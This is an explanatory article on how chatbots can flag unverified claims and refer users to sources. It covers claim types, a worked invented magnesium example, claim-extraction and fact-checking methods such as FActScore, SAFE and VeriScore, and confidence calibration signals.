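# Reminders in chatbot replies that flag unverified claims and point users to reputable sources

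## What unverified claims in chatbot replies are, and what a reminder is meant to do

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions using a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and writes by predicting which word is likely to come next. Much of what chatbots write is correct. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes accurate answers to many of them, but also outdated information presented as current and rules for one part of the UK presented as rules for all of it. Correct and incorrect statements can appear in the same reply, and they read alike.

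A reminder is text or a mark in the interface that alerts the user that a reply needs checking. The most familiar form is the general warning, a fixed notice on every reply that the assistant can make mistakes. A flag casts doubt on a particular answer, claim or word. A source referral names or links a place where the user can check a claim. Designers can combine these forms, and whether any of them works depends on what is wrong with the claim and what the user does next.

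### False, unverified, unverifiable, contested

A claim is a statement in a reply that could be true or false by itself. A sentence often contains several claims. People use four descriptions of claims almost interchangeably, but only one describes whether a claim is true.

A false claim conflicts with the facts, whether or not anyone has checked it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the old claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space.

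An unverified claim is one that nobody has yet checked against evidence. It may well be true, so "unverified" is a poor euphemism for "false". When a chatbot answers from its training alone, everything in the reply is unverified when it first appears, including the parts any encyclopedia would confirm. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), which concerns automated checking of scientific claims, sets the sensible default that a claim is not accepted until evidence establishes it, which is a much weaker stance than rejecting it.

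An unverifiable claim is one that the available evidence cannot settle. Some unverifiable claims concern private facts, such as "My boss yelled at me today", the example that Bhattacharjee and colleagues use. Others are too vague, and the criteria in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) rule out a claim about "the war" that leaves open which war. Others are about the future. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) excluded predictions, along with personal opinions, as unverifiable from *AVeriTeC*, a collection of 4,568 real claims taken from fact-checkers' articles.

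Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) point out in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* that a claim can be true or false even when the available evidence is too thin to decide it. The verdict "not enough information" describes a claim together with a particular set of evidence. A better search can overturn that verdict, so a checker who has searched badly should not call the claim unverifiable.

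A claim is contested when good sources disagree about it. Fact-checking datasets usually allow three verdicts (supported, refuted, not enough evidence), and Schlichtkrull and colleagues added a fourth for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking, because sources can legitimately interpret the same events differently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also separate contested claims from unsupported ones. For example, "Remote work is more productive" is contested because there is evidence on both sides, while "Turmeric cures arthritis" is unsupported because it is testable but the existing evidence does not back it up.

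However, two pages can contradict each other without there being a real dispute. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts these contradictions by cause and matches each cause to a reply. If research findings contradict each other, the chatbot should present both sides neutrally. If one page is out of date, it should use the newer one, and if a page is wrong, it should disregard it. Answering "sources differ" in the last two cases would suggest a controversy that doesn't exist.

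### Why the prose hides the difference

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students facing a hard exam. Training and testing reward plausible guesses over admitting uncertainty, so the models guess. They then state those guesses in the same confident tone as well-documented facts.

Readers' usual ways of judging a source do little to protect them from unverified claims in chatbot replies. *New sources of inaccuracy* notes that researchers trace human misinformation to cognitive bias, motivated reasoning or an attempt to deceive. A program that predicts words has no stake in the answer, so asking who benefits from a statement doesn't help the reader judge it. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new kind of problem.

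Readers also treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) explains that professional-sounding prose used to be hard to produce, which made it a rough signal of expertise. Language models now produce it regardless of what the author knows, but people still trust the signal. *Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026) contrasts chatbots with medicines and air travel, which people also trust without being able to check. Regulators, licensing bodies and auditors support that trust, whereas a chatbot's cues that invite belief come from the same system that produced the answer. A flag that the chatbot writes about its own reply has the same problem, which is one reason to refer users to sources outside the chatbot.

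### An invented reply about magnesium

The following reply is invented, and so is the trial in it. A user who sleeps badly has asked whether magnesium would help.

> Your body needs magnesium. Nuts, seeds and leafy greens are good sources. A 2021 Danish trial of 212 adults found that 300 mg a night cut the time they took to fall asleep by 31 percent. Magnesium works by bringing the nervous system back into balance. If you take it every evening, you will be sleeping better within a week.

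The sentence about nuts and seeds is well supported. The *Magnesium Fact Sheet for Consumers*, from the US National Institutes of Health's Office of Dietary Supplements, confirms both halves of it. But the sentence is still unverified for this user until somebody opens that page or one like it.

The Danish trial does not exist. The sentence citing it is an unverified claim that turns out to be false when somebody checks, yet it is probably the most convincing of the four. Illingworth (2026) describes a real case in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*. In April 2026, Claude summarised a paper for Illingworth as proof that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth had co-written the paper, a qualitative study of poetry workshops that did not look at memory, and remarks that such a figure "makes a sentence feel checked". Illingworth also reports that invented references have since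 nearly vanished from their own use of chatbots. The more common fault now is overstating what a real source found. The example would work almost as well if the Danish trial were real but had a weaker result than the sentence claims.

A real trial leaves records that readers can check. In *Magnesium Bisglycinate Supplementation in Healthy Adults Reporting Poor Sleep*, Schuster, Cycelskij and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 155 adults to 250 mg of magnesium a day or a placebo, and anyone can look up the trial's number in the German register. After four weeks, scores on an insomnia questionnaire had fallen by 3.9 points with magnesium and 2.3 with the placebo, a small difference. The invented sentence has more striking numbers but no author, journal or register entry to check.

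"Back into balance" is unverifiable as worded because no measurement would count against it. The sentence needs to be rewritten as a more specific claim before anyone can judge it. *Emerging Perspectives on Platelet-Activating Factor in Relation to Magnesium Levels*, a review article, describes magnesium as blocking one type of receptor on nerve cells (NMDA) and strengthening the signals of GABA, a chemical messenger that inhibits nerve activity. It calls the evidence for how magnesium affects sleep limited.

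The one-week promise is harder to classify. Schlichtkrull and colleagues' rule excludes it as unverifiable because it is about the future, but *Think Through Uncertainty* accepts claims of the form "if X happens, Y will follow", which includes the promise. Each rule picks out a different claim in the sentence. Nothing available tonight can settle whether this user will sleep better by next week, so the promise to that user is unverifiable. Whether people in general improve within a week is an empirical question, and the promise goes well beyond the modest benefit found at four weeks.

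All four sentences imply that magnesium helps people sleep, but the reply never quite states this, so a system that checked only the written sentences might never flag it. The sources do disagree about this claim. Schuster and colleagues cite an earlier review in which two trials showed improvements and three found no significant effect. NCCIH, the US government's centre for complementary medicine, says in *In the News* that there is too little rigorous evidence to tell whether the supplements work for sleep disorders. Cleveland Clinic's *Does Magnesium Help You Sleep Better?* (2026) quotes a physician who calls the evidence thin and adds that some people find magnesium helpful. The claim is contested, though the evidence is so weak that one could fairly call it unsupported instead.

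### From doubt to a changed decision

A reminder can affect a user's sleep, spending or beliefs only through a series of steps. First, the user must become skeptical, meaning they recognise that the answer may be wrong or need checking. They must then verify the answer by checking it against another source. This counts as verification whether or not it finds the error, but the check must succeed for the next step to follow. Finally, the result must change either what the user believes or their reliance, meaning the answer's influence on their judgment or decision. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) is the source of the distinction between skepticism, verification and reliance.

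The user who received the magnesium reply may never doubt it, because a sample size and a percentage look like the result of careful work. Or the user may doubt the wrong sentence, questioning the one about leafy greens and accepting the one about the trial.

A user who does doubt the trial may still not look it up, because it is late, the supplement is cheap, and the reply has already given an answer. Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes, which is a long time for somebody lying awake, even if it is short for a researcher with a reputation at stake. Jaidka and Cai treat the ability to verify and the motivation to do so as separate traits, and a reminder that supplies one will not help a user who lacks the other.

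A user who searches will not find the Danish trial but will find real research. Examine's *Does magnesium help with sleep?* mentions reviews in which magnesium shortened the time to fall asleep by about 17 minutes, though the reviewers considered the evidence insufficient. A hurried reader could mistake this for confirmation of the 31 percent figure and still believe the error after trying to check it. Asking the same chatbot for the reference is also risky, since a chatbot can invent a source and even a quotation from it.

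The last link can fail too. The user may learn that the trial is fictitious and buy the magnesium anyway. That is not necessarily a mistake, because the physician at Cleveland Clinic considers 100 to 200 mg a night a safe and reasonable way to try it, with cautions for people who take certain medicines or have kidney problems. A worse outcome is that the user decides not to buy it but a month later believes the claim again and tells a friend that magnesium gets people to sleep a third faster.

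Losses along the chain compound. If, for illustration, half of the users who reached each of the four links passed it, one in sixteen would end up with a changed decision or belief. Some users skip links. For example, a person can see a flag, distrust the whole reply and close the window without checking anything. That person now relies less on the reply but has learned nothing about magnesium.

It helps to distinguish what users feel about a chatbot from what they do and what they believe. Jaidka and Cai define trust as an attitude, the willingness to accept and act on a chatbot's output without independent verification. They cite a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries in which two thirds used AI regularly but fewer than half were willing to trust it. A reminder could lower trust further without changing how much people use chatbots.

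A reminder's effect is better measured by discernment, the gap between a person's belief in true claims and in false ones, than by whether belief rises or falls overall. Suppose the user rates their belief in the true nuts-and-seeds sentence at 80 out of 100 and in the false claim about the Danish trial at 70, a gap of 10. A reminder that lowers both ratings by 20 points makes the user more doubtful but no better at telling the two claims apart. A reminder that leaves the true claim at 80 and lowers the false one to 30 widens the gap to 50.

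### The working parts of a reminder

To produce the second result, a system has to do five jobs in order, and a mistake in an early one carries through to the rest.

The system first finds the claims. The sentence about the Danish trial contains at least three: that the trial took place, that it had 212 participants, and that they fell asleep 31 percent faster. The system also has to identify the "balance" sentence as containing nothing definite to check.

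Then it judges them, either against outside evidence or from signs of doubt in the model itself. The second route depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the answers given with it are right. If a model attaches 90 percent confidence to a hundred claims and seventy are true, its confidence is a poor guide to what needs a flag. (Jaidka and Cai use the same word for the fit between a user's trust and a system's actual abilities.)

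Next, the system decides whether to show a reminder. Flagging every unverified sentence would mark the one about nuts and seeds as well as the one about the trial, and would amount to a longer general warning.

The reminder's wording should then match the kind of problem. For the sentence about the Danish trial, it could say "I could not find this trial". For the promise, it could say "nobody can tell you how you will respond within a week". For the unstated claim about sleep, it could fairly say that studies conflict and most are small.

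The reminder's last job is to refer the user to a source. NCCIH's page would suit the question about sleep, and the NIH fact sheet would suit the sentence about food. A working link to a reputable page is not enough. The fact sheet covers magnesium but has nothing on how quickly people fall asleep. If the reply cited it for the 31 percent figure, the source would be real but the claim would lack citation support, meaning that the cited page does not say what the reply claims it says.

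## Extracting claims from a reply and checking them against outside evidence

Most of the software that extracts and checks claims began as a way to grade language models. Researchers wanted to know how much of a long answer was true, and paying people to look up every statement was slow and expensive. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split biographies written by language models into short statements and checked each one against Wikipedia. In 2024, SAFE (the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) checked only statements that evidence could settle. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced Claimify, which extracts claims and leaves the checking to other software.

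A system that writes reminders can reuse these programs, but errors that cancel out in a model's overall score can still mislead a user. If a checker wrongly passes ten claims and wrongly rejects ten others, the score is still right, but a user who sees the verdicts next to the sentences sees twenty wrong ones.

### Splitting the reply into claims that stand alone

FActScore splits a text into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information. Whole sentences are too coarse to check as single claims. In the biographies Min and colleagues collected from ChatGPT, sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40 percent of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The food sentence in the magnesium reply splits into three claims (nuts, seeds and leafy greens are each good sources), and the sentence about the Danish trial splits into at least three more.

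Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson split "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" by state, and note that one could continue down to "California exists". SAFE sometimes goes nearly that far. From a text about a Napoleonic museum, it extracted four overlapping claims, one of which was that Longwood House is a place. Usually, though, models split sentences much as people do. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced the same number of claims for 211 of 277 sentences, and where they differed, ChatGPT usually produced more.

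Studies disagree on whether splitting claims makes verdicts more accurate. Splitting might help because, when a model judges a compound claim in one pass, strong evidence for two parts can outweigh evidence against a third, as *CREDENCE* (2026) describes. *QuanTemp* (2024) found a large gain from splitting claims about numbers. But *Think Right, Not More* (2025), also on numerical claims, found that splitting lowered accuracy because some sub-questions led the model to side issues. *MiniCheck* (2024) found no consistent benefit at two to four times the cost.

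*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for the disagreement. On a collection of social media rumours, splitting claims improved accuracy when each sub-claim came with its own matching evidence, but not when every sub-claim came with the same evidence. Splitting also helps show which part of a sentence a reminder should flag, a benefit these accuracy figures don't measure.

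Each claim must then make sense by itself, because the search engine does not receive the rest of the reply. "They fell asleep 31 percent faster" is useless as a search. The system has to expand it to something like "In a 2021 Danish trial, 212 adults who took 300 mg of magnesium a night fell asleep 31 percent faster".

Claims extracted from a reply may need rewriting so that they can be understood on their own. FActScore can skip this step because the person whose Wikipedia article it checks is already identified. SAFE uses a language model to rewrite each claim separately. VeriScore gives the model up to three sentences before the current one and one after, so that the claims are complete when first extracted. Claimify sensibly uses brackets to mark words that it inferred and the reply never stated, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

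### What each method keeps and discards

FActScore and SAFE would extract a claim even from the sentence about bringing the nervous system "back into balance", because both treat every statement as verifiable. VeriScore extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with details such as time and place, and leaves out advice, fiction and opinion.

Claimify works in three stages. It first removes unverifiable content, rewriting the sentence if only part of it is verifiable. It then looks for ambiguity, such as a "they" that could refer to two groups. If it determines that readers who saw the context would not agree on one meaning, it discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. Finally, it splits the remaining text into claims.

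| Method | What it extracts | How it restores context | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Every piece of information | It does not | Nothing automatically; human annotators set aside irrelevant facts |
| SAFE | Every piece of information | Rewrites each claim separately | Claims that a model judges irrelevant to the question |
| VeriScore | Events and states that evidence could settle | Reads the neighbouring sentences | Opinion, advice, fiction and other unverifiable content |
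| Claimify | Verifiable content with one clear meaning | Clarifies the sentence before splitting it | Unverifiable content and sentences that stay ambiguous |

Metropolitansky and Larson compared three of these methods on 396 answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat, running each with GPT-4o. Three annotators had labelled 6,490 sentences from the answers by whether they contained a factual claim. SAFE extracted claims from more than 93 percent of the sentences that contained none. VeriScore almost never did this, but it extracted nothing from 32 percent of the sentences that did contain a claim, compared with 6 percent for Claimify. Claimify's inventors also designed the test, though the human labels make this less of a concern.

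Song and colleagues had earlier asked three annotators to compare the VeriScore and SAFE claim lists for 120 texts, and the annotators chose VeriScore's 93 percent of the time. The two results are compatible, because the annotators' instructions emphasised avoiding unverifiable content, which VeriScore does well. The omissions matter more for a reminder, because no later step can recover the Danish trial if the extractor misses it.

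Discarding unverifiable content is fair when grading a model. But a user still sees the "balance" sentence, and if the system flags other sentences and leaves that one unmarked, the user may assume it passed the check. A reminder system should therefore keep the sentences it discards and record why. Claimify already produces suitable labels, "No verifiable claims" and "Cannot be disambiguated".

### Choosing what to check first

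VeriScore extracts about 23 claims to check from a 14-sentence reply, according to *VeriFastScore* (2025). Few users would read 23 verdicts. Fact-checking organisations had a similar problem with political speech, which contained far more claims than their staff could check. Researchers responded by building programs that score how much a sentence needs checking, usually called its check-worthiness.

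ClaimBuster, the first of these programs, sorts sentences into those with no factual claim, those with an unimportant one, and those with one worth checking. According to *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021), it was trained on human labels, using features such as sentiment, names, parts of speech and claim length. It scores and ranks the sentences so that a fact-checker can start at the top. *Gradient-Based Adversarial Training on Transformer Networks for Detecting Check-Worthy Factual Claims* (2020) describes how the Duke Reporters' Lab used ClaimBuster to email fact-checkers a daily list of the top claims from television and social media.

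CheckThat!, a series of competitions between research teams, compares such rankings on shared data. *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab on Automatic Identification and Verification* (Atanasova, 2018) describes an early round on political claims. It followed previous work that took its labels from nine fact-checking organisations and covered 5,415 sentences from four debates in the 2016 US presidential campaign. Fact-checkers usually comment on a repeated claim only once, so the organisers added the other instances by hand. Otherwise a program would have learned that the same claim was worth checking in one sentence and not in another.

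Wikipedia's verifiability rules similarly require articles to be supported by reliable secondary sources, and editors ask for a citation where one is missing. *Citation Needed* (2019) collected data from editors of several language editions, built a taxonomy of reasons why statements need citations, and tested models that predict whether a sentence needs one and why. In a reminder, the predicted reason could be more useful than a score such as "check-worthiness 0.83", because a user who reads "This figure has no source" knows what to look for.

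None of these rankings applies directly to a private conversation. Labels from presidential debates reflect what matters to voters, and Metropolitansky and Larson regard check-worthiness as subjective. For the magnesium user, the claim about the trial should be checked first because it is the most likely to persuade them to buy the supplement. An error about leafy greens would do very little harm. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) used a similar rule for long research reports, which can contain hundreds of claims. They sampled claims by importance and risk of error, and gave specialists 40 from each report.

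### Searching for evidence and reaching a verdict

VeriScore sends the claim itself to Google and collects up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a short extract (snippet). SAFE can write up to five searches for one claim, using the results of each to refine the next. FaStFact, a newer method described in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), skips the search when the model's confidence exceeds 0.995 and reads full web pages for the remaining claims.

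Giving a checker more evidence does not reliably help. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, tested one version of their checker, running on GPT-4o-mini, with different amounts of evidence. It caught 16 percent of the unsupported sentences with ten search results, 11 percent with twenty, and 9 percent with extracts from full pages. They suggest that the extra text brings in irrelevant material that confuses the model. But adding a second, narrower search for whichever part of the sentence the first had left unsettled raised the share of unsupported sentences caught from 16 to 52 percent.

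The system then compares the claim with the evidence. VeriScore labels a claim supported only if the evidence backs every part of it and contradicts none. A claim is contradicted if the evidence goes against at least one part and nothing supports that part. Every other claim is inconclusive, either because the evidence does not address some part or because the results conflict.

Some systems check a claim in smaller steps. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) prompts a model to write up to ten questions that cover the claim and answer them from numbered sources. The model then rates its agreement with each of four possible verdicts on a scale of 1 to 5 before choosing one.

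If the system has split a sentence into parts, it must also combine their verdicts into one. *CREDENCE* gives a cautious rule, under which one refuted part refutes the whole sentence. If no part is refuted but at least one lacks evidence, the sentence lacks evidence. The sentence counts as supported only if every part is supported. A majority vote would be risky because a sentence that named a real trial and gave the right number of participants but invented the result would pass by two votes to one.

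Checking the magnesium reply shows that its food claims are supported. The claim about the Danish trial is harder to check. A search will find real studies of magnesium and sleep, but none of them contradicts the claim, because a modest result in one trial is compatible with a large result in another. The correct verdict is therefore "not enough evidence", even though the claim is false.

### The share of claims supported

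Researchers usually summarise the verdicts on a reply as a single fraction. If a method extracts $N$ claims and finds support for $S$ of them, the score is

$$P = \frac{S}{N}$$

A model's FActScore is the average of this fraction over all the prompts it answers. Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind it: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source does not conflict with itself. These assumptions hold fairly well for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but not for health advice checked against the web.

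The fraction of supported claims also depends on how finely the method splits the reply, even when the reply and the evidence stay the same. Suppose it extracts seven claims from the magnesium reply: one that the body needs magnesium, three about food, and three about the trial. The first four have support, so the score is 4/7, or 57 percent. If the method treats the food sentence as one claim, two of five claims have support and the score drops to 40 percent.

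A model can raise its score by saying very little, so VeriScore also rewards quantity. It sets a target $K$, a typical number of claims for that kind of question, and computes

$$R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With $K = 8$, the seven-claim version of the magnesium reply has $R = 0.5$ and a final score of about 53 percent. Researchers still use this formula; *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, applies it with GPT-5 as the checker. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it favours longer replies, even when a short one would do. The magnesium user can't tell from either number which sentence to doubt, so a reminder has to use the individual verdicts.

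### Agreement with human checkers, and cost

For the original FActScore study, freelancers checked biographies of 183 people written by three systems of the time. Two people checked a tenth of the material and agreed on 96 percent of the facts from InstructGPT, 90 percent from ChatGPT and 88 percent from PerplexityAI. The work cost about $4 per biography. Min and colleagues then automated the checking, and the best automated version for each system came within two percentage points of the human score.

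That figure describes the total, and Min and colleagues caution that the method is imperfect on individual facts. In one of their comparisons, ChatGPT judged single facts more accurately than a weaker model, but most of its errors were unsupported facts it marked as supported, so its totals were often too high. The weaker model made errors in both directions, which cancelled out and left its totals closer to the human ones. A developer choosing a checker for reminders would want ChatGPT's accuracy on single facts but would have to address its leniency.

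Song and colleagues asked three annotators to judge 320 claims against search results. All three judged 50 of the claims and agreed unanimously on 82 percent of those, so the task is reasonably well defined. Checking 400 replies with commercial models cost $1,038, or about $2.60 each. *VeriFastScore* reports that each reply takes roughly 100 seconds and 60 calls to a model or search engine, which is too slow for a chatbot user waiting for an answer. SAFE is slower still. Song and colleagues needed 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another with it, and they note that its accuracy had been tested only on the FActScore biographies.

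These results are from 2023 and 2024, and the same methods have done worse on harder tests. Huang and colleagues built a benchmark of 621 claims from AI-written research reports in fields such as public health and environmental engineering. SAFE, run on GPT-4.1, classified 55.9 percent of the claims correctly, and VeriScore 52.5 percent. A new checker, which reads the documents it finds and generates follow-up questions about them, reached 83.4 percent. It cost $1.16 per claim, or about $27 for a reply with 23 claims. Checking related claims ten at a time reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76.3 percent.

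The same study casts doubt on human agreement as a yardstick. Huang and colleagues gave claims to specialists with PhD-level training, who were working on reports about their own research areas, and hid some claims with known answers among them. The specialists were right about only 60.8 percent of the hidden claims, though most of these contained deliberately planted errors and so were harder than average. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from AI checkers, they reached 90.9 percent. They were much better at judging a case laid out for them than at building one themselves, which is encouraging for reminders that show their evidence.

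Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, focused on the more dangerous error, passing an unsupported claim as supported. They tested several methods on 6,954 human-labelled claims from long answers. Their own checker, EAVer, groups claims about the same subject, searches only for groups where its confidence is low, and keeps notes so that one search can be used for several claims.

| Method | Unsupported claims passed as supported (Zheng and colleagues) | Searches per reply (Zheng and colleagues) | Correct verdicts on research claims (Huang and colleagues) |
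|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 47% | 36 | not tested |
| SAFE | 66% | 107 | 56% |
| VeriScore | 50% | 19 | 53% |
| VeriFastScore | 36% | 16 | not tested |
| EAVer | 36% | 3 | not tested |
| DeepFact's checker | not tested | not tested | 83% |

EAVer makes checking far cheaper, but it still passes more than a third of the unsupported claims. The underlying model matters as well as the method. Claude Opus 4.8, with no search at all, passed 42 percent, fewer than FActScore, SAFE or VeriScore did on the older GPT-4.1. Skipping some searches, as EAVer does, can also cause errors. In a separate test, 85 percent of its verdicts on high-confidence claims were right, so relying on confidence alone would let a fair number of errors through.

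### Lost context and errors that carry forward

An extracted claim can match its source sentence but omit context needed to check it. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search might find that he opposes regulation in healthcare, and a fact-checker could then reject the claim even though the original sentence was accurate.

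To measure the problem, the researchers wrote a fuller version of each claim, searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. With Google Search, the verdict changed for between 11 and 13 percent of claims, depending on the extraction method. Claimify did best by a small margin. In some other cases, both versions had support but the evidence was about the wrong thing. A search for "Miller has been described as an architect" could return a designer of buildings when the sentence was about the architect of an immigration policy.

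The same error can occur with the Danish trial. If the extractor shortens the claim to "magnesium helps people fall asleep faster", the search will find real reviews that reported such an effect. The checker may then mark the claim as supported, and the user would see a tick beside an invented trial.

Some sentences lose their point when they are split into separate claims, however carefully it is done. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A checker can confirm both the victory and the reputation without learning whether one led to the other. Causal claims are common in health advice, so this problem will come up often.

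Mistakes in one step also limit what the later steps can do. SAFE's relevance check is meant to remove claims unrelated to the question, but in five texts that Song and colleagues examined, it removed 11 percent of 211 claims, and 58 percent of those were relevant. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) examined its remaining errors and concluded that better splitting does not fix a poor search or a faulty comparison.

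A system that extracts claims and then checks them can miss many unsupported ones, even when both steps work well. Claimify captured about 88 percent of the verifiable content in its test, and EAVer caught about 64 percent of unsupported claims in its own. If both rates held in one system, it would catch around 56 percent of the unsupported content in a reply. This rough estimate is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different data.

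### Unreliable pages, copied pages and breaking news

A checker that compares a claim with a page establishes only that the two agree. This property is called groundedness, and *MiniCheck* is an example of a small model trained to judge it. Companies sell groundedness checks as guardrails, software that screens a chatbot's output before the user sees it. They are useful when the documents deserve trust, as with a company's own refund policy. (Applied to a page that the reply cites, the same comparison measures citation support.)

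On the open web, a guardrail of this kind can pass a false claim because an unreliable page makes the same claim. If a supplement shop's blog repeated the 31 percent figure, the guardrail would treat the invented trial as grounded. Huang and colleagues make the same objection to checking research reports only against their own citations, since a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Good sources also contain errors. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article that listed one award for a film in a table but claimed several in the text, citing a news story that did not support the larger number.

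Copying makes a claim look better supported than it is. If ten shops repeat one press release, a checker that treats each search result as separate evidence will count ten sources instead of one. None of the scores above measures whether the supporting pages were independent. A system could at least group pages with near-identical wording and look for the original, which for a medical claim would usually be a trial record or a journal article.

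Claims are also harder to check when little has been written about their subject. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80 percent for well-known people to 16 percent for obscure ones. PerplexityAI's score fell by half, even though it could search the web. A checker that searches for the same obscure people will find equally few pages about them.

In the first hours after a breaking news event, there may be only a few reports, many of them based on the same agency story, and some of the details will turn out to be wrong. A live search is still better than a fixed reference such as a saved copy of Wikipedia, which cannot cover the event. But an early verdict can quickly become outdated, so the system should show when it searched and search again if the user returns to the conversation the next day. It should also avoid labeling a claim "supported" when every page traces back to one report.

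### When "no evidence found" turns into "false"

Searches seldom turn up evidence that contradicts a claim. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims, and the evidence supported 55 percent, contradicted nine (2.8 percent), and was inconclusive for the remaining 42 percent. They merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into an "unsupported" category of 144, which is reasonable for a score. If a reminder called all of these claims false, the evidence would justify that for only nine of them.

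More effort does not always settle the inconclusive claims. Song and colleagues investigated 15 of them by hand. Two were too vague to check, and reading the full web page confirmed one. Further searching on the other twelve found weak evidence against one and no evidence for or against the remaining eleven.

FActScore has the same weakness. Annotators marked a statement that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities as unsupported because his Wikipedia page did not mention it. In another case, Wikipedia did contain the information, but on a different page from the one the annotators had checked.

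The problem is worst for specialist claims, where a snippet rarely states the point directly. Huang and colleagues found that checkers relying on snippets often label a claim "unsupported" when a search fails. On their benchmark, VeriScore recognised only 37 percent of the supported claims and SAFE 41 percent, so a reminder system built on either would have wrongly flagged most of them. On the more general answers that Zheng and colleagues used, the same two methods made the opposite error and passed at least half of the unsupported claims. A developer therefore cannot assume that a checker that is too lenient on everyday questions will also be too lenient on medical ones.

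Current systems are also poor at distinguishing the two negative verdicts, "refuted" and "not enough evidence". Wang and colleagues compared methods on 2,468 sentences using balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each verdict. Their checker scored 74 percent when it only had to separate supported sentences from the rest, a task on which guessing would score 50 percent. When it also had to distinguish the two negative verdicts, it scored 57 percent and VeriScore scored 52, compared with 33 for guessing.

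How much a failed search means depends on whether a true claim would have left a record. A private donation may leave no trace online, so finding nothing is only weak evidence against it. Clinical trials normally do leave a record, so if a careful search of registers and medical databases finds nothing, that is good evidence that the Danish trial does not exist. A quick web search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, so the reminder should include what the system searched, for example "I searched two trial registers and a medical database and found no trial matching this description".

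## Estimating doubt from the model itself

A search for the Danish trial ends in a verdict of "not enough evidence", which a true but obscure claim would also get. The model that wrote the sentence can provide more evidence. It may have given "31 percent" only a slightly higher probability than "17 percent", and it might describe a different trial if asked again. Researchers have used patterns like these to develop four signals of doubt that don't require a search.

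| Signal | Input | Output | Extra cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | The probability the model gave each word as it wrote | A score for each word or sentence | Almost none | The probabilities, which some companies withhold |
| Stated confidence | A request to say how sure the model is | A percentage | A few more words | Text only |
| Agreement | Several fresh answers to the same question | A measure of how much they differ | Usually 5 to 20 more answers, plus comparing them | Text only (some versions also use probabilities) |
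| Activation probe | The numbers the model computes internally as it writes | A probability of error for each word or answer | Milliseconds, after costly training | The model's internals |

### Ranking and calibration

One way researchers score these signals is by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures ranking. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A perfect signal scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5.

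Calibration error measures how far confidence departs from accuracy. The usual version sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, write it as

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $n$ is the total, $\bar{p}_b$ is the average confidence and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share correct. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 95 percent confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 55 percent, of which 22 are right. The gap is 20 points in the upper bin and zero in the lower one, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20, or 0.12.

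A signal can do well on calibration error and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. A model that states 70 percent confidence in every answer and is right 70 percent of the time has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help a reminder system choose what to flag. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with stated confidence in a small model that forecasts events. Both had an AUROC of about 0.76, but calibration error was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for stated confidence. When the model stated 93 percent confidence, it was right 70 percent of the time.

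Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27 in the stated confidence of four models. Fitting a correction curve to earlier answers cut these errors to between 0.005 and 0.032. This kind of correction never reverses the order of two answers, so it does little for a signal that ranks them badly. AUROC is therefore the first measure to check for a system that only picks sentences to flag. Calibration matters more if the system shows a percentage beside the claim, though how users react to that percentage is a separate question.

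### Word probabilities

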